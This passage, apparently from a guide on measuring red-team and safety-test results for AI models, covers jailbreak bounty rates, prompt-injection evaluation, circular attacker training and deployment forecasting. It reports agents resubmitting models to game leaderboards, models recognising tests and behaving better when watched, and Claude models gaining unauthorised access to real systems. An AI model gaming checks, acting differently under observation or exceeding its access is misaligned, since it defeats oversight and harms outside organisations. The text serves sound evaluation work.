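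The table gives the paper's counts, with standard (Poisson) 95% intervals added.

| Version | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
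| Final version, which also uses the model's internal signals | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final version was the most robust. It had the lowest rate, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. If the first and final versions were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final version about 15% of the time. The comparison is also approximate because the versions protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

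The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. One finding in that time is consistent with a true rate from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. If they had found nothing, the upper limit on the rate would have been 3/1,736, or about one finding per 580 hours.

#### Hours from people who found nothing

Only one person found a high-risk jailbreak in the final version, and it took them 30 hours. The other red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours without finding one, so 30 hours is not a good estimate of what a typical attacker needs. Averaging only the successful testers' times leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes the target look easier to break than it is. Testers should record everyone's hours, including those of people who found nothing, and divide the number of findings by the total hours.

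Time to first finding can also hide large differences between attackers. When the four models in Erdem's study succeeded at all, their first success came after about 15 to 30 seconds, but the share of runs in which a model broke into all three services ranged from 25% to 85%. A report should therefore include the share of testers or runs that never succeeded.

The value of an hour of testing also depends on who does it. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find jailbreaks that worked across the questions for the third version in the table. Testers should record volunteer, specialist and computing hours separately. They should also state what information the attacker had, what the attack cost, and when they decided to stop. Stopping right after a finding makes the rate look higher than continuing for a planned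 number of hours.

### An uncertainty budget

An *uncertainty budget* lists everything that could make a measurement wrong, with an estimate of how large each error could be. Engineers use it to decide which error to reduce first. The table gives one for the example test, in which the attacker broke 3% of goals.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the share of goals broken | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
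| Sampling of goals | 1.4% to 6.4% | More goals from more distinct sources |
| Judge | Up to 4.5% if it missed three successes; up to 27.5% in the worst case | Check more of the attempts it marked as failures |
| Attacker run | 0.2% to 5.8%, from five campaigns | More independent campaigns |
| Attacker strength | Unknown | Use a stronger attacker, and report the effort |

The worst case for judge error assumes that the judge missed all 49 successes that the manual check could not rule out, each on a different unbroken goal, which is unlikely. If the team also checked 300 of the attempts that were not standard refusals, plus some of the refusals, and found no successes, the worst case would fall to about 7.5%.

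The team can combine the uncertainty from goals and attacker runs by squaring the two standard errors, adding the squares and taking the square root. The standard error from goals is about 1.2 percentage points, and the standard deviation between campaigns is about 2.3. The combined standard error is therefore about 2.6 points for a single campaign and about 1.6 for the average of five. This method counts a little of the chance variation twice, so it slightly overestimates the error. A second campaign on the same goals would reduce the combined error to about 2.0 points. Using the same number of attempts on 200 additional goals in a single campaign would leave it between 2.1 and 2.4.

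The team should report the judge's errors as a separate range instead of including them in this sum. After the manual check, these errors can only put the true score above 3%, and repeating the campaign with the same judge would repeat many of them.

There is also no number to add for attacker strength, so the team has to state it next to the score as a condition. In the example, the team could write that a named version of an attacking model succeeded on 3% of the goals on a given date, with 25 attempts per goal and no access to the target's internals.

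## From a test score to a claim about deployment

The example test's score of 3% describes how one attacker did under test conditions. People who rely on such a score usually want to know how often attacks will succeed once the product is in use. A developer has to measure both test scores and real failures to find out whether better scores mean fewer failures.

### Three measurements of one defence

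Anthropic did this for the classifiers that protect the reasoning its models write before answering, which is hidden from users. The test tasks came from mathematics, science and programming, and a leak counted as substantial if its completeness passed a set threshold. The table compares the changes 智东西 reports for the fixed replays, Anvil's adaptive attacks and real traffic.

| Measurement | Before | After | Change |
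|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, replayed: share missed | 31.5% | 0.4% | 79 times lower |
| Anvil, adapting to the defence: requests until half its sessions leaked (Opus 5.5) | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times higher |
| The same for Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times higher |
| Real traffic: success rate of extraction attempts (Opus 5) | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.3 times lower |
| The same for Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% | No successes left |

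All three measurements improved, so better test results went with fewer real leaks, but the size of the improvement differed. The replay suggests an almost complete fix, while Anvil could still get through with about three times as many requests. On Opus 5, the change in real traffic was much closer to Anvil's result than to the replay's. This comparison is rough because the units differ and Anvil's figures are for Opus 5.5.

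*The Distillation Game* found a similar gap in tests of defences meant to stop people from training a copy of a model on its outputs. Copies trained with more weight on the most useful examples recovered substantially more ability than tests with passive copies had suggested.

Traffic figures also have weaknesses. They include only the attempts that the developer recognises as attacks, and attackers who keep failing may move to another model, which changes the mix of those who remain. An observed rate of 0% from 100 independent attempts is also consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

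Part of the drop in real attacks may also come from other defences that Anthropic changed over the same period. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published a month before it announced Anvil, reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by unauthorised copiers by around 90% to 99%. These copiers often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and closing accounts would reduce the data they collect even if each remaining attempt were as likely to succeed as before. The amount of stolen data and the success rate per attempt should therefore be reported separately.

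A developer could partly separate the causes by running the old and new classifiers on the same live requests, with only the new one able to block. Any difference in what they flag would then come from the classifiers alone. The comparison would still understate the old classifier's relative performance if attackers had already learned to get past it, or overstate it if they had adapted to the new one.

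### When the attacker also trains the defence

A test is circular if the same attacker generates both the attacks used to train a defence and those used to test it, because the target can score well by learning to resist the attacks that attacker tends to generate. In the email assistant campaign, the attacker found 18 of an estimated 24 or more attack families, and about 95% of its future successes would belong to those 18. If the developer blocked all 18 and the attacker kept generating attacks in the same way, its success rate would fall by about 95%, even though an estimated six or more families would still work.

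OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of material out of training to make it harder for the model to pass the test through familiarity.

| Kept out of training | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's prompt injections | GPT-Red | Resistance between just over 50% and 89%, across this row and the next |
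| One dataset from each domain, and the whole domain of agentic coding | GPT-Red | See above |
| A new exercise in the scenarios of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, practising on GPT-5.6 | Just under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| The competition's original attacks | People, in 2025 | Resisted all of them, after a person corrected one wrong verdict |

The test in the first row is demanding. The researchers measured how often each attack worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Resistance of 50% to such attacks therefore doesn't mean that half of all attacks would succeed. The exercise in the third row also left out the filters that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so its success rate is higher than a real attacker's would be. No model could reach 100% on some scores because of errors and ambiguities in the grading.

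Direct prompt injections showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six test sets, and resistance to one especially hard class of attack rose from 5.2% to 95.9%. Five of the sets consist of GPT-Red's attacks. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people attacked each other's prompts.

These hold-outs are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of attacks. They vary the scenario, the domain and the strength of the attack, but most keep the same attacker. The human attacks come from a different source, but people wrote them for earlier models and could not revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's replies. None of the four rows includes an unfamiliar attacker that can adapt. FAR.AI's outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include one either, because it used jailbreaks fixed in advance.

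Testers can use two attackers of similar strength, A and B, to measure how much familiarity with an attacker raises a target's score. They train one copy of the target on attacks from A and another on attacks from B, then test both copies against both attackers. If each copy resists 95% of attacks from the attacker it was trained on and 70% from the other, 25 percentage points of the 95% score come from familiarity.

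### Improving a model against its own tests

The same problem arises with benchmarks that involve no adaptive attacker. In Anthropic's 2026 study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small models on ten problems, each with three to five public tests that the agents could optimise for. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the retraining closed. It ranged from 26% to 96% across the problems.

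The researchers then looked for signs that the models had only learned the tests:

- The agents never saw one further benchmark for each problem, and the operating system blocked access to its data. For prompt injection, the agents worked on text-based tests while the hidden benchmark used an agent with tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.
- The researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained.
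- Petri found safer behaviour for almost every problem and conversation length.

Petri is the strongest of these checks, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, and that selection slightly inflates the chosen method's score on the benchmark. In a later trial, agents improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by optimising its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The improved version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

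The variety of tests mattered, because when the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Anthropic researchers had a similar result when they trained a model on ethical dilemmas much like those in a test of harmful behaviour by agents. The model did better on that test but not on separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

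The study also shows how methods that deserve closer scrutiny can pass a check for lost abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but scores for following instructions still fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods passed because, with only 200 questions, a drop had to reach roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Researchers who report "no significant loss" should therefore also give the smallest loss their test could have detected.

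A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but a team without a log of every submission would have had trouble noticing the reruns.

### Forecasting failures in use

Safety tests usually contain difficult prompts, and a model's results on them may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's test results with real conversations from several GPT-5 releases. The tests used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content in real conversations changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The tests correctly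 predicted the direction of seven of these changes, about as many as guessing would.

The researchers' alternative, deployment simulation, works in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the replies, and treat the rate of each failure as a forecast.
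4. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide: 29% to 77% for the difficult prompts and 67% to 99% for the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

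Attack tests are still needed because these results concern common failures in ordinary conversations, whereas a deliberate attacker searches for the rare input that works. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A developer needs the simulation to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, and an adaptive attacker to estimate how hard it is to cause one on purpose.

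Outsiders can't sample a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected to tool use as for the others. Public chats are therefore reasonable for checking a chatbot, but poor for checking a system that uses tools, such as the email assistant.

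### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure this recognition by giving a model transcripts and asking whether each came from an evaluation or real use. They summarise the answers as an AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

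In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured values of up to 0.83 across nine leading models, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found values from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. These figures depend partly on the transcripts used, because models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use, whichever model did the rating.

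Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal signals of each of the six models it examined.

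#### The effect on scores

There is much less evidence on how far recognition changes a score. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores can become optimistic upper bounds on safety.

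One estimate comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising suspicious or artificial content. The share of tests in which the model mentioned being evaluated fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The increase may not come entirely from reduced recognition, because altering a model's internals can affect its behaviour in other ways, but it is large enough to cast doubt on a perfect score.

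Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Testers using a simulated environment should check its isolation themselves before every campaign.

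#### Making tests more realistic

The simplest improvement is to remove obvious clues that the scenario is a test. The email assistant's mock inbox contains a file called test-file.txt, which no real user would bother to protect. A worthless file with an ordinary name, in an inbox full of plausible messages, would be just as safe to use and less conspicuous.

Tools are harder to imitate, because their responses depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate these responses for coding agents. They tested it with and without the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids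 and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

Testers can measure the effect on their own score by running the same attacks in a plain and a realistic environment. Suppose 6 of 200 goals are broken in the plain inbox and 11 in the realistic one, with 5 broken in both. Then one goal is broken only in the plain inbox and six only in the realistic one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. A small test can therefore miss a real effect, and the team may need several hundred more goals to measure it.

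### A template for reporting a score

The template below is filled in for the example test. The dates and the name of the attacker are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Email assistant, release of 2 November 2026, with the same instructions and filters as the live product |
| Threat model | A stranger controls the body of one incoming email. The attacker also sees the assistant's replies, which a real stranger would not |
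| Attacker and date | Model A, version 2, revising each attack after feedback; 9–20 November 2026. The developer has not trained the assistant on its attacks |
| Budget | 25 attempts at each of 200 goals, repeated in five separate campaigns |
| Result | 6 of 200 goals broken in the first campaign (3%), and an average of 3% over all five |
| Judge error | People confirmed 15 of 65 reported successes. They found none among 300 of the other 4,935 attempts, which leaves room for up to 49 missed successes |
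| Coverage | All ten categories of harm; text in English only. A longer campaign found 18 attack families, out of an estimated minimum of 24 |
| Interval | 1.4% to 6.4% for the choice of goals; 0.2% to 5.8% for variation between campaigns. Missed successes could raise the first campaign's score to 4.5%, or to 27.5% in the worst case |
| Recognition of the test | Not measured |
| What would void the score | A new model, tool, permission or filter; a stronger attacking model; a newly published technique that works; a confirmed attack in real use by a method outside the 18 families; a fault in the judge or the test environment |

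The report should keep empty fields and mark them "not measured" rather than omit them, so that readers can see what is missing and the team can see what to measure next.

The entries support only the claim that in November 2026 this attacker achieved about 3% of these goals with 25 attempts at each, which doesn't make the assistant "97% safe". The company can't predict how many real attacks will succeed by multiplying the success rate per attempt by the number of malicious emails it receives, because real attackers choose their own goals and techniques. It can publish a forecast of confirmed attacks per month and later report how many occurred, as Williams and colleagues did for ordinary failures.

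### Questions for an outside reviewer

A reviewer needs the records behind the template as well as the finished table. These questions are a good place to start:

1. **Did the testers attack the same configuration that people use?** The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting disabled both blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 contractors. A test of the public product would not have covered their access.
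2. **Has the target trained on this attacker's work?** If so, the reviewer should ask for results from an adaptive attacker that played no part in training.
3. **How many campaigns did the team run, and does the report include all of them?** The reviewer should compare the report with the full log of runs, including those that crashed or that the attacker's own safeguards blocked.
4. **Can the reviewer relabel a random sample of attempts?** The sample should include reported failures, with the judge's verdicts hidden.
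5. **How easily does the target recognise the test?** Li and colleagues recommend publishing this measurement beside the safety score.
6. **Which result would have stopped the release, and when did the developer decide that?** A limit chosen after the campaign can be set just above whatever the score turned out to be.
7. **What has happened in real use since the test?** The reviewer should ask for confirmed attacks, the method the developer uses to find them, and any other defences that changed over the same period.
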